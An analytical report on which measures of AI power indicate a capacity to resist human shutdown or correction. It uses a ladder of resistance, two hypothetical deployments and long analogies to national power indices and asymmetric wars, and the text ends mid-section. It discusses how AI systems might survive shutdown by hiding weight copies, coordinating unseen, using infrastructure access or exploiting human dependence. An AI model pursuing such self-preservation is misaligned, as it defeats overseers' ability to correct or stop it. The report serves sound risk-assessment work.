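# Which measures of AI power indicate capacity to resist human control

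## What it means for an AI system to be able to resist human control

People who run an AI system normally keep some means of correcting it, restricting it or switching it off. The system can resist human control to the extent that it could make those means fail. Researchers and lawmakers mostly discuss this as "loss of control". California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical incidents that developers of advanced models should report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it among the risks developers must assess. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date", and a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails technically counts as loss of control.

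An AI model is stored as its weights, a large file of numbers produced by training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and each running copy is called an instance. An agent is a model that can use software tools over many steps. It might read a bug report, edit the code, run the tests and email the result. Compute means either the hardware, mostly specialised chips, or the number of calculations used to train and run models. Oversight means the people, rules and monitoring software used to check what a system does and intervene. "Switching off the AI" is ambiguous because stopping one instance leaves any others running. Even if all of them are stopped, a person or an agent with the right access can start more from the weights.

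### A working definition

From here on, capacity to resist control means the probability that a determined human attempt to correct, restrict or stop AI systems in a given setting fails if the systems resist. This is a working definition for comparing measures of AI power. "Resist" refers to a system's behavior and its effects, and does not imply that the system has feelings or awareness.

"Loss of control" has no agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) reviews existing definitions and finds disagreement over how intelligent the system has to be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they can get it back. It finds no fixed meaning in aviation, nuclear power or the car industry either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) criticizes writers for rarely establishing what control is before discussing its loss,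 and defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That is too broad for this report, because a drought can take away a farmer's control in this sense without resisting anything. But the paper also insists that control always belongs to somebody, at some level, and the working definition needs to include that point. An engineer can lose control of an agent that the company's security team can still stop, and the company can lose control of one that a government can still stop, so the probability that an attempt at control succeeds depends on who makes it.

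An AI system's capacity to resist human control also depends on how it is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) highlights three features of the deployment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and which actions it has permission to take. Stix and colleagues use a very similar list. A model that can create new cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that the same model lacks as a customer service chatbot. A model's test scores alone therefore can't show whether it could resist control in a particular deployment.

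A system's capacity to resist is separate from its inclination to resist, which tests of power-seeking try to measure. According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that offers the opportunity. The working definition takes the propensity as given and covers the other two. The overall chance of losing control through resistance is the chance that the system resists times the chance that it succeeds if it does. Suppose one deployment has a 1% chance of resisting and a 90% chance of succeeding if it does, while another has a 20% chance of resisting and a 5% chance of succeeding. The overall chances are nearly equal, at 0.9% and 1%, but safety depends almost entirely on successful training in the first case and on locks, monitors and off-switches in the second. Inclination and capacity are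 not perfectly separate, because a competent system might resist only when the odds favoured it. The few attempts anyone observed would then be an unrepresentative sample.

Alignment and control are distinct for a similar reason. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note that a system which robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, but that developers may also control a misaligned system if their safety measures are good enough. An aligned system can also have a large capacity to resist that it never uses.

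A model can become more capable in general, for example by getting better at chemistry, without becoming harder to shut down. The abilities that Bengio and colleagues consider relevant to resisting control include pursuing long-term goals autonomously, deceiving people, recognising a test, evading monitors and copying itself to new hardware. Experts disagree about which combination would suffice. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence from 19 studies on eight properties of this sort. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Two of the studies covered self-copying, the property closest to surviving a shutdown, and their findings conflicted. All of this evidence concerns models released up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to today's models. The properties also include both abilities, such as self-copying, and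 what are largely tendencies, such as reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well on a test. Findings about abilities do not transfer to tendencies, or vice versa.

Resisting control also doesn't require the power to take over. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways a takeover might affect people. AI systems might exercise illegitimate power over them (domination), deprive them of the means to build a decent life (incapacitation), or end humanity's influence over where civilisation goes (disenfranchisement). Bales argues that AI systems could gain power without automatically causing any of these, and that the most radical forms would require extremely strong AI power, which so far only speculative arguments predict. A system would need much less power to hold on to a rented server for a month against its owner's wishes, and it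 would then have resisted control without disempowering anyone.

### Degrees of resistance

Resistance can succeed to different extents, and it helps to picture a ladder with four rungs.

- Delaying a correction: people want to change the system or roll it back, and it holds them off for some hours or days before they succeed.
- Surviving a shutdown attempt: after the people responsible have tried to stop the system, some instances are still running, or the weights sit somewhere from which the system can restart.
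- Lasting against a sustained response: the system keeps going after those people have understood what happened and returned with more staff, other companies, network operators and the police.
- Prevailing: people give up, or no longer have the means to try.

Each deployment has a separate probability of reaching each rung, and the probability for a higher rung cannot be higher than for a lower one. A system might have a 60% chance of delaying a rollback and well under a 1% chance of surviving a month-long hunt. A single figure for "the capacity to resist" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the rung.

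Much of the disagreement over how to define loss of control is about how much resistance a system must be capable of. Under the bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate, a system that deviates from its designers' rules could count as a loss-of-control scenario even if it doesn't resist control. Bengio and colleagues set a much higher threshold, reserving the term for cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The Gladstone Action Plan, a policy proposal that Stix and colleagues quote, sets the highest threshold of the three, a system so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain its impact.

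Stix and colleagues sort the cases by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). They distinguish three degrees: "deviation", which is easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. The order of the degrees depends only on persistence. An agent that delays a correction by twenty minutes while controlling a power grid could do terrible damage and still count as a deviation, and a forgotten copy could run for years on a university server without hurting anyone. Their plot of 12 scenarios from the literature is not much help with such cases, because they used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence.

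### Active and passive loss of control

The ladder describes active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine or evade oversight. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight themselves. Uuk and colleagues describe how competition and trust might lead organisations to hand over important decisions, which then grow more complex and opaque until effective intervention is no longer practical. This does not require any AI system to resist. Chin and colleagues go further, arguing that disruption alone can make people lose control without AI gaining any.

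*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a quick, overt takeover from a slow build-up of vulnerabilities until something triggers a loss of control. This distinction is separate from whether the loss of control is active, since an agent could actively undermine oversight in small steps over a year.

The working definition covers only active loss of control, because a passive loss involves no attempt for the AI to defeat. In practice the two can overlap. Suppose a hospital depends on an AI system for its drug orders. If the managers never try to switch it off because they cannot do without it, the loss is passive. If they do try and the system exploits that dependence to make them back down, it has defeated an attempt, so the case belongs on the ladder.

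### Power over someone, about something

Political scientists encountered most of these difficulties decades before AI systems became a concern. They usually start from Max Weber's definition of power as the opportunity to get one's will in a social relationship, "also against resistance" (translation used in Kitchen 2026, *Methods of National Power Analysis*). In 1957, Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* gave a definition that could in principle be calculated. One actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. A policeman who makes drivers all turn left has some power over them, while a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right has none, because they were going to do that anyway.

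Dahl's measure of the amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability of the response if the actor does something, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if the actor does nothing. In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99% if Dahl threatens to fail him. Dahl's power over whether Jones reads the book is therefore 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

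For AI systems, the response of interest is the failure of a human attempt at control, and the capacity to resist control, as defined above, is p₁. But shutdowns also fail for reasons unrelated to resistance, such as someone revoking the wrong password or a backup restarting by itself. If an attempt fails 30% of the time when the system resists and 10% of the time when it does not, then M is 0.2. Someone planning a shutdown needs to know the 30% failure rate, while the difference of 20 points shows how much of it is due to the AI's resistance. Dahl confined the formula to relations among people, so applying it to software extends it, but only mildly, because M does not depend on what the actor intends.

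Power in this sense is always over someone and about something. Dahl could make ten students turn up for a Friday exam, and he asked whether that was more or less power than the New Haven police had over illegally parked students, half of whom they could get to move. He thought the question had no answer, because no single scale combines what people are made to do, how many do it, and how much more likely they become to do it. In a study with two colleagues, he ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Some senators ranked very differently on different issues, which an overall ranking would have hidden. Senator McCarran came last on foreign policy but was in the top group on taxes, while Senator Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy but was in the bottom group on taxes.

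In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin argued that any analysis of a state's power should specify who is influencing whom, and with respect to what. A list of resources reveals little about power until we know what they are to be used for. Resources can even be liabilities, as in Baldwin's example of a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatens the voters with nuclear attack. For an AI system resisting control, the "whom" is whoever is trying to stop the system, and the "what" is the attempt to stop it. Influence over share prices or what teenagers watch is a kind of power, but it counts here only if it changes the outcome of that attempt.

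### Two mistakes in judging power

Kitchen, writing in May 2026 about how governments assess each other's power, warns against the exercise fallacy, which confuses power with its successful use. Power is a probability of prevailing, so a powerful side can still lose. Hardly anyone concludes from the Vietnam War that the United States was the less powerful side. Likewise, if an AI agent survives a shutdown because a tired administrator stopped the wrong process, that shows little about its chances next time. And a system that has never escaped human control may still be able to, since it may never have tried.

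Dahl's study of senators shows how easily agreement with an outcome can be mistaken for influence over it. He had no record of what senators did before a vote, so he measured their influence using the votes themselves. He recognized the flaw in this method and called it the problem of the chameleon. A senator who waits to see which way the Senate is leaning, and then votes that way, will look like one of its most influential members.

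The vehicle fallacy confuses power with the resources that produce it. Kitchen illustrates this with a bottle of whiskey on a shelf. The whiskey has the capacity to make someone drunk, but only if somebody drinks it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker and the company. Dahl had made much the same point about the base of power, his term for everything an actor could exploit to change another's behaviour. He described the base as "inert, passive" until someone uses it.

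Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally. What a sum of money can do depends on how much everyone else has, so a figure that accounts for the distribution measures power, or comes close. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it supports measuring power by counting resources, but it rules out most of the counts people actually use, such as the total number of chips. One relational measure is the number of chips that would still be running an hour after their owner decided to stop them, but hardly anyone publishes it.

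Kitchen advises spelling out the causal chain, which has two links. The first is whether the figure accurately measures the resource. The second is how likely the resource is to produce a particular effect, and under what conditions. A chip count can be exact and still not establish the second link.

### Two deployments of the same model

We can test the measures on two hypothetical deployments. Both run the same model weights, so they have the same skills and the same inclination, if any, to resist human control after training. They differ only in setting and scale.

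| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips | 100,000, in one company's data centres | 200, spread over several owners |
| Revenue | $20 billion a year | None |
| Freedom to act | Needs approval for every consequential act | Works for days without approval |
| Infrastructure | Nothing without approval | Administrator access to a regional electricity operator |
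| Cutting it off | The company can do it in minutes | No single owner can stop all of it |

There are five obvious ways to measure the power of AI systems: the number of copies, their total compute, AI's share of the economy, how long and how freely the systems work on their own, and what infrastructure they can operate and how far it still needs human labour. A has 500 times as many copies as B and 500 times as much compute, and B's revenue is too small to register. Someone who had only those three figures would send every inspector to A.

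Yet if both deployments began to resist tomorrow, A's million instances would have a few minutes before anyone checked on them, and they could do nothing of consequence in that time without a person's signature. B would have days before anyone was due to check. Its several owners would have to find one another before acting, and B has some control over the electricity supply. B therefore looks better able to delay a correction, and probably to survive a first attempt at shutdown.

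That judgement could be wrong. If the electricity operator can revoke B's account in ten minutes, the most alarming line in the table gives B only ten minutes of resistance. Two hundred chips are few enough to track down, and neither deployment has a clear prospect of holding out against a government that kept trying for a month. So the test for each of the five measures is whether it ranks B above A on the lower rungs, and whether it does so because of something that would still matter once people had started trying to shut the systems down.

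## Why totals of national resources picked the wrong winners

Ranking Deployments A and B by their chips or instances is similar to how political scientists and intelligence analysts have compared states for decades. They add up what each state has and expect the state with more to prevail. Their totals can be checked against dozens of wars and hundreds of smaller disputes, many of which had a clear winner. No count of AI systems has had a comparable record to check it against so far.

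### What goes into the totals

The total that turns up most often in research on war is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced it in 1972 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on conflicts since 1816. It has six components, which *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists with their units:

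- military spending
- military personnel
- iron and steel production, in tons
- energy consumption, in the equivalent of tons of coal
- total population
- urban population

To get a state's score for a given year, researchers divide each of its six figures by the world total and average the resulting shares:

CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) ÷ 6

The score runs from 0 to 1. A state that scored 1 would have all the world's soldiers, steel and people.

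A hypothetical farming empire might have 30% of the world's people, 20% of its city dwellers and 20% of its soldiers, but only 4% of military spending, 3% of energy use and 1% of iron and steel. These shares average 13%, so its CINC is 0.13. An industrial state with 3% of the people, 10% of the city dwellers, 5% of the soldiers, 15% of military spending, 20% of energy use and 25% of iron and steel would have the same CINC. Three of the six components count people, so a state can score well by having a large population.

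Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. It counts bread, for example, but not the flour a baker bought to make it. GDP is not one of CINC's components, although Reardon (2019), in *Article Review 122*, lists it as one. Scholars of great powers have traditionally used GDP to compare how much wealth states could extract from their societies for use abroad. But a warship and a rice harvest of equal value add the same amount to GDP, even if the farmers eat all the rice and leave none for the state to tax.

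GDP is "gross" in the narrow accounting sense that it doesn't deduct the wear on machines and buildings. A gross measure of power is gross in a wider sense, because it also doesn't deduct the resources a country uses to keep itself running. A net measure deducts those resources and counts what is left for a contest.

### Three contests the totals got wrong

*The Power of Nations*, a 2018 article by the political scientist Michael Beckley, collects some of the worst failures of these totals. During the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60, China's GDP and defence budget were both more than twice Britain's. China had 800,000 troops, and the British force numbered 7,000. Britain won both wars, took Hong Kong and forced China to open its ports. The troop comparison is not quite fair, since it sets an empire's whole army against one overseas expedition. But the total was misleading for the same reason,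 because it included all 800,000 men when most of them were never going to be where the British were.

Japan also defeated China, with fewer advantages than Britain had. China was larger on every total when they fought in 1894–95, but Japan won within a year and took Taiwan. By GDP or CINC, China looked like a superpower during decades when foreign armies kept beating it.

The third case is the Cold War. Ray Cline, who had been the CIA's deputy director for intelligence in the 1960s, published an index in 1977 that made the Soviet Union twice as powerful as the United States. His formula was:

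Power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

C stands for population and territory, E for the economy, M for military strength, S for strategic purpose and W for national will. The first three are totals, but Cline judged the last two himself, so some of the Soviet lead may reflect his opinion of American resolve. Fourteen years later the Soviet Union no longer existed. According to Reardon, the gross indicators had shown Soviet power rising, while a net indicator showed a long decline.

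Beckley picked rivalries in which gross and net measures disagree, so these cases show how badly a total can mislead but not how often. Inferring power from results also risks the exercise fallacy, since a weaker side sometimes wins by luck. China lost to Britain twice and then to Japan, so luck is unlikely to explain its defeats. Luck is a more plausible explanation for the Cold War, which happened once and ended in a collapse that Cline's index was not built to forecast.

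### Three kinds of cost

Beckley's explanation is that large countries can have large bills. He sorts what gross totals leave out into production, welfare and security costs.

Production costs are the resources a country uses up, and the damage it does, in making things. Beckley gives China's state-owned companies as an example in his reply to critics of his book *Unrivaled*. Private firms generate most of the country's wealth, he writes, but state-owned firms receive 80% of loans and subsidies, which keeps many loss-making firms in business. GDP includes what those firms produce without subtracting the capital they waste.

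Military budgets have the same defect. The Soviet Union spent 2% to 3% of its GDP on military research, yet it lagged the United States by a generation or more in 15 of the 20 most critical military technologies. Spending measures inputs, as Kitchen points out, and cost overruns, corruption and veterans' pensions all raise it without adding usable weapons. Until 2025 NATO asked its members to spend 2% of GDP on defence, and some could count pensions towards that target. Spending also leaves out whatever a country bought in earlier years and still has.

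Welfare costs are the resources needed to keep people alive and reasonably content. Gross measures of power ignore them, because they include what people produce without subtracting what they consume. A farming family in nineteenth-century China, for example, might grow a ton of rice and eat nearly all of it. The crop counts towards GDP and the family counts towards CINC, but an emperor who wants to build a navy can use very little of either. A hundred million such families produce an enormous total, but only a small share of it is surplus. People also provide soldiers and taxes, so they are not purely a burden.

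Security costs are the resources a country spends on policing itself and guarding its borders. China fought the second Opium War during the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed millions of people and nearly brought down the dynasty. Troops holding down a province can't also defend the coast. The Soviet Union's security costs included support for its allies in Eastern Europe. Geography also affects these costs. The United States has oceans on two sides and weak neighbours, while China has long land borders and several neighbours it might have to fight.

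It is debatable how much these costs constrain a state. In *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* (Layne), a collection of reviews of Beckley's book with his response, Joshua Shifrinson observes that Germany and the Soviet Union both became great powers while neglecting their people's welfare. Reardon makes a similar point about North Korea, but adds that depriving the population eventually endangers the regime. A state must therefore pay some of these costs every year, but a ruthless enough government can defer others during a crisis. How much it can defer depends on how long the crisis lasts.

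### A shortcut for net power

The obvious remedy is to draw up a balance sheet for each country, with assets on one side and costs on the other. Beckley does this in detail for the United States and China, but the data do not exist for enough countries and years to repeat it across two centuries of wars. He therefore proposes a proxy that needs only two familiar figures:

Net power ≈ GDP × GDP per person

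GDP is a proxy for a country's size. GDP per person is a proxy for how much the country has left after providing for its people, and for how efficiently it turns money into military strength. An example with two invented countries shows the effect of multiplying GDP by GDP per person.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 60 |
| Population | 100 | 10 |
| GDP per person | 1 | 6 |
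| GDP × GDP per person | 100 | 360 |
| Share of the two countries' GDP | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Share of the two countries' net index | 21.7% | 78.3% |

Country A is well ahead on gross output. Its share of the combined total falls to about a fifth on the net index, because it spreads its output over ten times as many people. The same calculation for 1870 gives Britain three times China's power, which fits the outcomes of their two earlier wars much better than GDP does.

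The proxy does not subtract anything, however. It rests on a hunch that richer populations leave more to spare and field better forces, which gives no basis for choosing how much weight income per person should get. Beckley gives it the same weight as GDP itself. If the formula used the square root of income per person, Country A's share would be about 40%. If it used the square, the share would be about 4%. Country B leads in all three versions, so the ranking is fairly robust in this example, but the size of the lead is close to meaningless. Any claim that one country has "three times" another's net power, including the figure for Britain, has the same weakness.

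### How often each measure named the winner

Beckley tested the proxy against GDP and CINC on 54 wars and 276 disputes. The disputes were confrontations in which states threatened, displayed or used military force against each other. For each contest, he checked whether the side with the higher score won.

| Measure | Wars won by the higher-scoring side (of 54) | Disputes won by the higher-scoring side (of 276) |
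|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68%, about 37 | 64%, about 177 |
| CINC | 70%, about 38 | 64%, about 177 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 78%, about 42 | 70%, about 193 |

A coin toss would pick the winner in about 27 of the wars. The gross measures get ten or eleven more right, which is respectable for measures that supposedly leave out so much. The net proxy gets another four or five right, but it is still wrong about 12 wars and more than 80 disputes.

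A gap of four or five wars is small. The comparison depends only on wars where the measures disagree, because a war where both predict the same winner can't show which is better. If the net proxy and GDP disagreed about only five wars and the proxy was right about all of them, a coin flip would do as well one time in 32. If they disagreed about fifteen and the proxy was right about ten, a coin flip would do at least as well 15% of the time. The gap of about 17 disputes is harder to attribute to chance, but the disputes are not independent. A large share of those where the net measure did better involve China and Russia, so the test partly checks the same two countries repeatedly.

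Reardon suspects that this is the main reason for the improvement. The net proxy may help mostly with countries that are both populous and poor, and GDP and CINC would then be adequate for other countries. Beckley calls the gross measures "logically unsound" and "empirically unreliable". Reardon thinks the historical cases support Beckley far better than the statistics do, and asks why measures with such serious flaws do as well as they do. Beckley also replaced GDP and CINC with his proxy in the models of earlier published studies to see whether they fitted the data better. Reardon was unimpressed by the size of those gains too.

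Part of the answer is probably that most contests are easy to call. *The Balance of Power and War* reports that the various measures of power are all strongly correlated, so choosing one over another is unlikely to make much difference to a study. The United States outranks Luxembourg on any of them, and pairs like that dominate any large dataset. This is compatible with Beckley's cases, because a measure can match the others on almost every pair and still fail on the few contests where people most need it.

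Beckley's sample also leaves out wars fought by coalitions, including both world wars, the largest trials of national resources on record. It excludes contests with unclear outcomes as well, which is reasonable in a test of who wins but a serious omission when judging capacity to resist control. Resistance ranges from delaying a correction to prevailing, so a weaker side that forces a stalemate has partly succeeded. Dropping the draws removes some of the contests in which the smaller total was enough to hold out.

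A measure that predicted winners well might still not predict whether a fight will start. The textbook chapter tests this with data on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, using the ratio of their CINC scores. In one version of the analysis, the stronger a country was relative to another, the more likely it was to start a confrontation. In another version, unequal pairs were less likely to have a confrontation at all. The chapter presents these findings as contradictory, though they could both be true. The predicted change in the probability of conflict was negligible in both versions, so total resources, already a weak guide to a country's capacity, are nearly useless for predicting its inclination to fight.

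### What the critics said

Emma Ashford makes the most direct criticism of the proxy in her roundtable review. She agrees that analysts should measure net power, and thinks that GDP times GDP per person performs better than GDP or CINC. But she objects that the formula contains no figure for security costs, investment flows or human capital, several of which Beckley calls essential. A rich country that spends half its budget on suppressing a rebellious province would get the same score as an equally rich country at peace. Beckley organised his reply around three other questions and did not defend the formula against this objection.

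Doing the full accounts by hand avoids the problem but creates others. Ashford points out that Beckley's figure for American security spending leaves out a separate war fund and the National Guard, while his figure for China includes domestic security. Beckley also counts natural resources as an asset for the United States but marks Russia down for depending on oil and gas. Each choice can be defended on its own, but together they show that whoever decides what counts as a cost strongly influences which country ranks higher.

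Daniel Nexon criticized an earlier version of Beckley's argument in *American Relative Decline?* (2012), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva. Beckley had stressed that the income gap between the average American and the average Chinese person had widened by $17,000 since 1991, even though China was growing much faster. Nexon replied that by this logic the United States should worry about Luxembourg, which then had the second-highest average income in the world, at $84,000. Luxembourg's economy was about $41 billion, compared with $15 trillion for the United States.

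This objection does not defeat the 2018 proxy, which multiplies income by size. On Nexon's own figures, the United States would score about 200 times as high as Luxembourg. Nexon's other point is harder to answer. Low incomes can make it cheaper to develop, build and field military forces, since soldiers and shipyard workers cost less. In Beckley's formula, low incomes always count against a country. Beckley would reply that poor countries use their forces less efficiently, and China's wars support that claim. But Nexon also points out that Nazi Germany lost to the United States and the Soviet Union despite fielding more sophisticated weapons than they did.

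Shifrinson's objection matters most for the question of resistance. By Beckley's own account, the United States had nearly nine times the Soviet Union's net resources, yet the Soviet Union competed with it for over forty years. We therefore can't tell whether the weaker side can hold out just by knowing which side has more. Shifrinson argues that there must be some threshold above which a weaker state becomes a serious opponent, but Beckley never says where it is.

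Beckley answers that a challenger need not match the United States but must be "in the same ballpark", and that the Soviet Union was. Its economy was about 60% the size of America's in dollar terms, its income per person was half as high, it matched American technology in many military fields, and it outspent the United States on defence. By his figures, China's economy was as large relative to America's when he wrote, but its income per person was only a fifth as high. This is a good argument that the Soviet Union was a stronger rival than China was at that time. But Beckley in effect concedes Shifrinson's main point, because nobody has measured the threshold for being "in the same ballpark".

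Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, tried to find the threshold of resources a state needs to compete as a great power. Lind started from a list of states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990, and examined their resources. Many had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP but still competed with it vigorously. Lind puts the Soviet Union at about 44% of American GDP at its peak. One weakness of the method is that it takes the list of great powers as given and derives the threshold from it. Still, the results suggest that parity is the wrong benchmark. If a state with a third of the leader's output can keep up a rivalry for decades, showing that a party is weaker is not enough to show that it is harmless.

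Mauro Gilli, the third reviewer in the roundtable, worries that new technology could turn liabilities into assets. China's shrinking working-age population counts against it now, but if machines take over most jobs, a country with fewer workers to support might be better off. Beckley replies that the United States has three to six times China's share of the value added in artificial intelligence, robotics and similar industries. That may settle who would gain from the change, but not whether a measure that divides output by population would still indicate anything about power once people no longer produced most of the output.

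### Subtracting the costs, or counting the weapons

Surplus domestic product, which Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed in 2020, makes an actual deduction. It is a country's GDP minus the least its population needs to stay alive:

Surplus = GDP − (subsistence cost per person × population)

If subsistence costs 0.5 per person, Country A from the earlier example has 100 − 50 = 50 left, and Country B has 60 − 5 = 55. Country B leads narrowly, whereas it led by 3.6 to 1 on Beckley's proxy. If subsistence costs 0.3 per person, Country A leads by 70 to 57. The two countries are equal when subsistence costs about 0.44 per person.

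The comparison shows how much of B's advantage in Beckley's index comes from something other than feeding people. That part reflects an assumption about efficiency and technology, which may well be correct but which the formula never separates out. Surplus domestic product is more transparent, since a critic can change the subsistence figure and immediately see how the result changes. But it covers less, because it makes no allowance for police, borders, allies or badly run factories, and a state might spend the surplus on palaces.

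Mark Souva's measure of material military power scores the military strength that states actually had in each year from 1865 to 2019, rather than the economy that might have paid for it. This avoids the welfare problem, because a country that has a battleship has already fed the people who built it. However, the measure cannot show what a state could build next year, which matters in a long war but hardly at all in a short one. It also doesn't show how many of a state's forces are free to fight, which was the problem with China's 800,000 soldiers.

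Other researchers have stopped looking for a principled formula and have fitted the weights to the outcomes of past disputes. Kitchen doubts that any single total can work, because analysts choose the components and their weights more or less arbitrarily, then check whether the ranking looks sensible. A ranking that passes this check mostly confirms what the analysts already believed about who was powerful.

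### When the figure moves and the power does not

All these measures also depend on how accurately statisticians count. In 2014 Nigeria rebased its GDP, updating the reference year behind its estimates, and the figure rose by 89% although the economy itself had not changed. As Kitchen remarks, no serious scholar would conclude that the country had become almost twice as powerful, though many formulas for national power would imply it.

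Beckley's proxy makes this worse. Multiplying GDP by GDP per person is the same as squaring GDP and dividing by population, so any error in GDP enters twice. Nigeria's revision would have multiplied its score by 1.89 × 1.89, or about 3.6. Surplus domestic product can be even more sensitive if subsistence takes up a large enough share of GDP. If that share were half of the old figure, an 89% increase in GDP would nearly triple the surplus. CINC would not have changed at all, but this is a weak defence of it, because the reason is that its only economic components are steel and energy.

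Beckley's formula also magnifies the disagreement over the size of the Soviet economy. His figures, 60% of American GDP and 50% of American GDP per capita, give the Soviet Union a net score of 30% of the American total. Lind's estimate of 44% of American GDP, with the same population, gives about 16%, roughly half as much. For China, Gilli cites analysts who think official GDP is 10% to 20% too high. A 20% overestimate would inflate the net score by 44%.

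A net measure can therefore be noisier than a gross one, even when it is closer to the right concept. Deducting costs helps only if the costs are known, and a formula used as a proxy for them can magnify errors in the gross figure.

### What to deduct from a total of AI resources

Each kind of cost has a counterpart in an AI deployment. The counterpart of production costs is wasted work. If a thousand agents write code, but half of the code fails or a second thousand agents have to check it, then neither the number of agents nor the hours they run measures what they could get done against an opponent.

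An AI system's welfare costs are whatever it must keep receiving to stay running, and it matters who supplies them. Chips need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and rented servers need someone to pay the bill. A state can put off some of its welfare spending in a crisis, and a deployment might similarly drop its customers' work and use those instances for something else, though the customers would notice the diversion within minutes. Electricity is more like food, because chips cannot run without it even briefly.

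Agents that resisted a shutdown would have security costs, because to survive they would need spare copies of the weights, places to hide them, and a way to coordinate without being seen. A gross count includes the capacity used for this as if it were available for other purposes.

An AI system's chips usually belong to the people who would be trying to stop it, so before deducting upkeep from its total resources, one has to deduct whatever those people can take away. This has no real parallel among states, since China's rice and soldiers did not belong to Britain. Deployment A's 100,000 chips all sit in the data centres of the company that would give the order to stop it, so the company can take away nearly all of them within minutes. Deployment B would lose its 200 chips more slowly, one owner at a time, and the chips still running in the meantime would have to cover the power, the failed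 work and the hiding.

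## How a side with fewer resources resists a stronger one

Beckley's net proxy still gave the wrong winner in 22% of the wars and 30% of the disputes he tested. Luck and bad data probably account for some of those errors. But a total of resources also leaves out what each side has to do with them. A conqueror has to reach the other side's territory, defeat its forces and then hold the territory, while the defender only has to prevent that or prolong the war until the conqueror withdraws. AI systems resisting a shutdown would usually be in the defender's position, since they would only need to keep some copies running.

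The Vietnam War is the best-known case of a weaker side resisting a stronger one. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) calculates the difference in strength. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million military personnel, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 military personnel. He multiplies the two figures for each country, then halves the American result because a great power has commitments elsewhere. On this measure the United States was 49 times as strong as North Vietnam, or 53 times with allies included. Yet American combat troops left in 1973 without securing a viable, noncommunist South Vietnam.

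### Unequal stakes

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, points out that the Vietnamese could not invade the United States, and the Algerians who fought France from 1954 to 1962 could not invade France. The war was total for the Vietnamese and Algerians, because they faced occupation, but limited for the outside powers. A government in a total war puts fighting ahead of everything else it does, whereas a limited war has to compete with welfare spending and low taxes. The longer a limited war lasts without visible results, the more people ask why they are paying for it.

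The insurgents therefore have to survive and keep inflicting losses. As Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." Dead soldiers and wrecked equipment help the insurgents only when they cause political trouble in the enemy's capital. Occupying troops are easy to attack if they spread out to control territory, but they leave areas unguarded if they concentrate. Sending more troops solves that problem but makes the war a heavier burden at home.

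By Mack's account, the French and US governments lost the political ability to send more troops to Indochina and Vietnam. Both countries still had soldiers to send. At the 1968 peak, American troops in Vietnam were less than 0.25% of the US population. Only 3% of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 defeat that broke France's will to continue.

Mack argues that this can also happen to dictatorships, because members of the ruling elite argue among themselves over a war's losses and expense, even when they don't have to worry about voters, as the Soviet Union didn't when it crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. His example was Portugal, which was still fighting in Africa as he wrote. A coup overthrew the Portuguese government in the spring of 1974, after he had finished the article but before it was published.

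A bigger difficulty is that unequal stakes can't be enough for the weaker side to win. The stakes were just as unequal in the nineteenth century, when European armies usually crushed resistance quickly. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, but failed to hold it after 1946 with nearly 200,000. Mack recognises this difficulty and adds a condition borrowed from Mao, that the weaker side must refuse to fight on the stronger side's terms. Otherwise, it will not last long enough for anyone to tire of the war.

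### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft makes that condition the main explanation. He doubts that stakes follow from relative power. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics from 1899 to 1902 because it had convinced itself that the fate of its empire depended on southern Africa, and American leaders came to believe that their country's credibility depended on South Vietnam. Unequal stakes also don't explain why some lopsided wars end in months and others last a decade.

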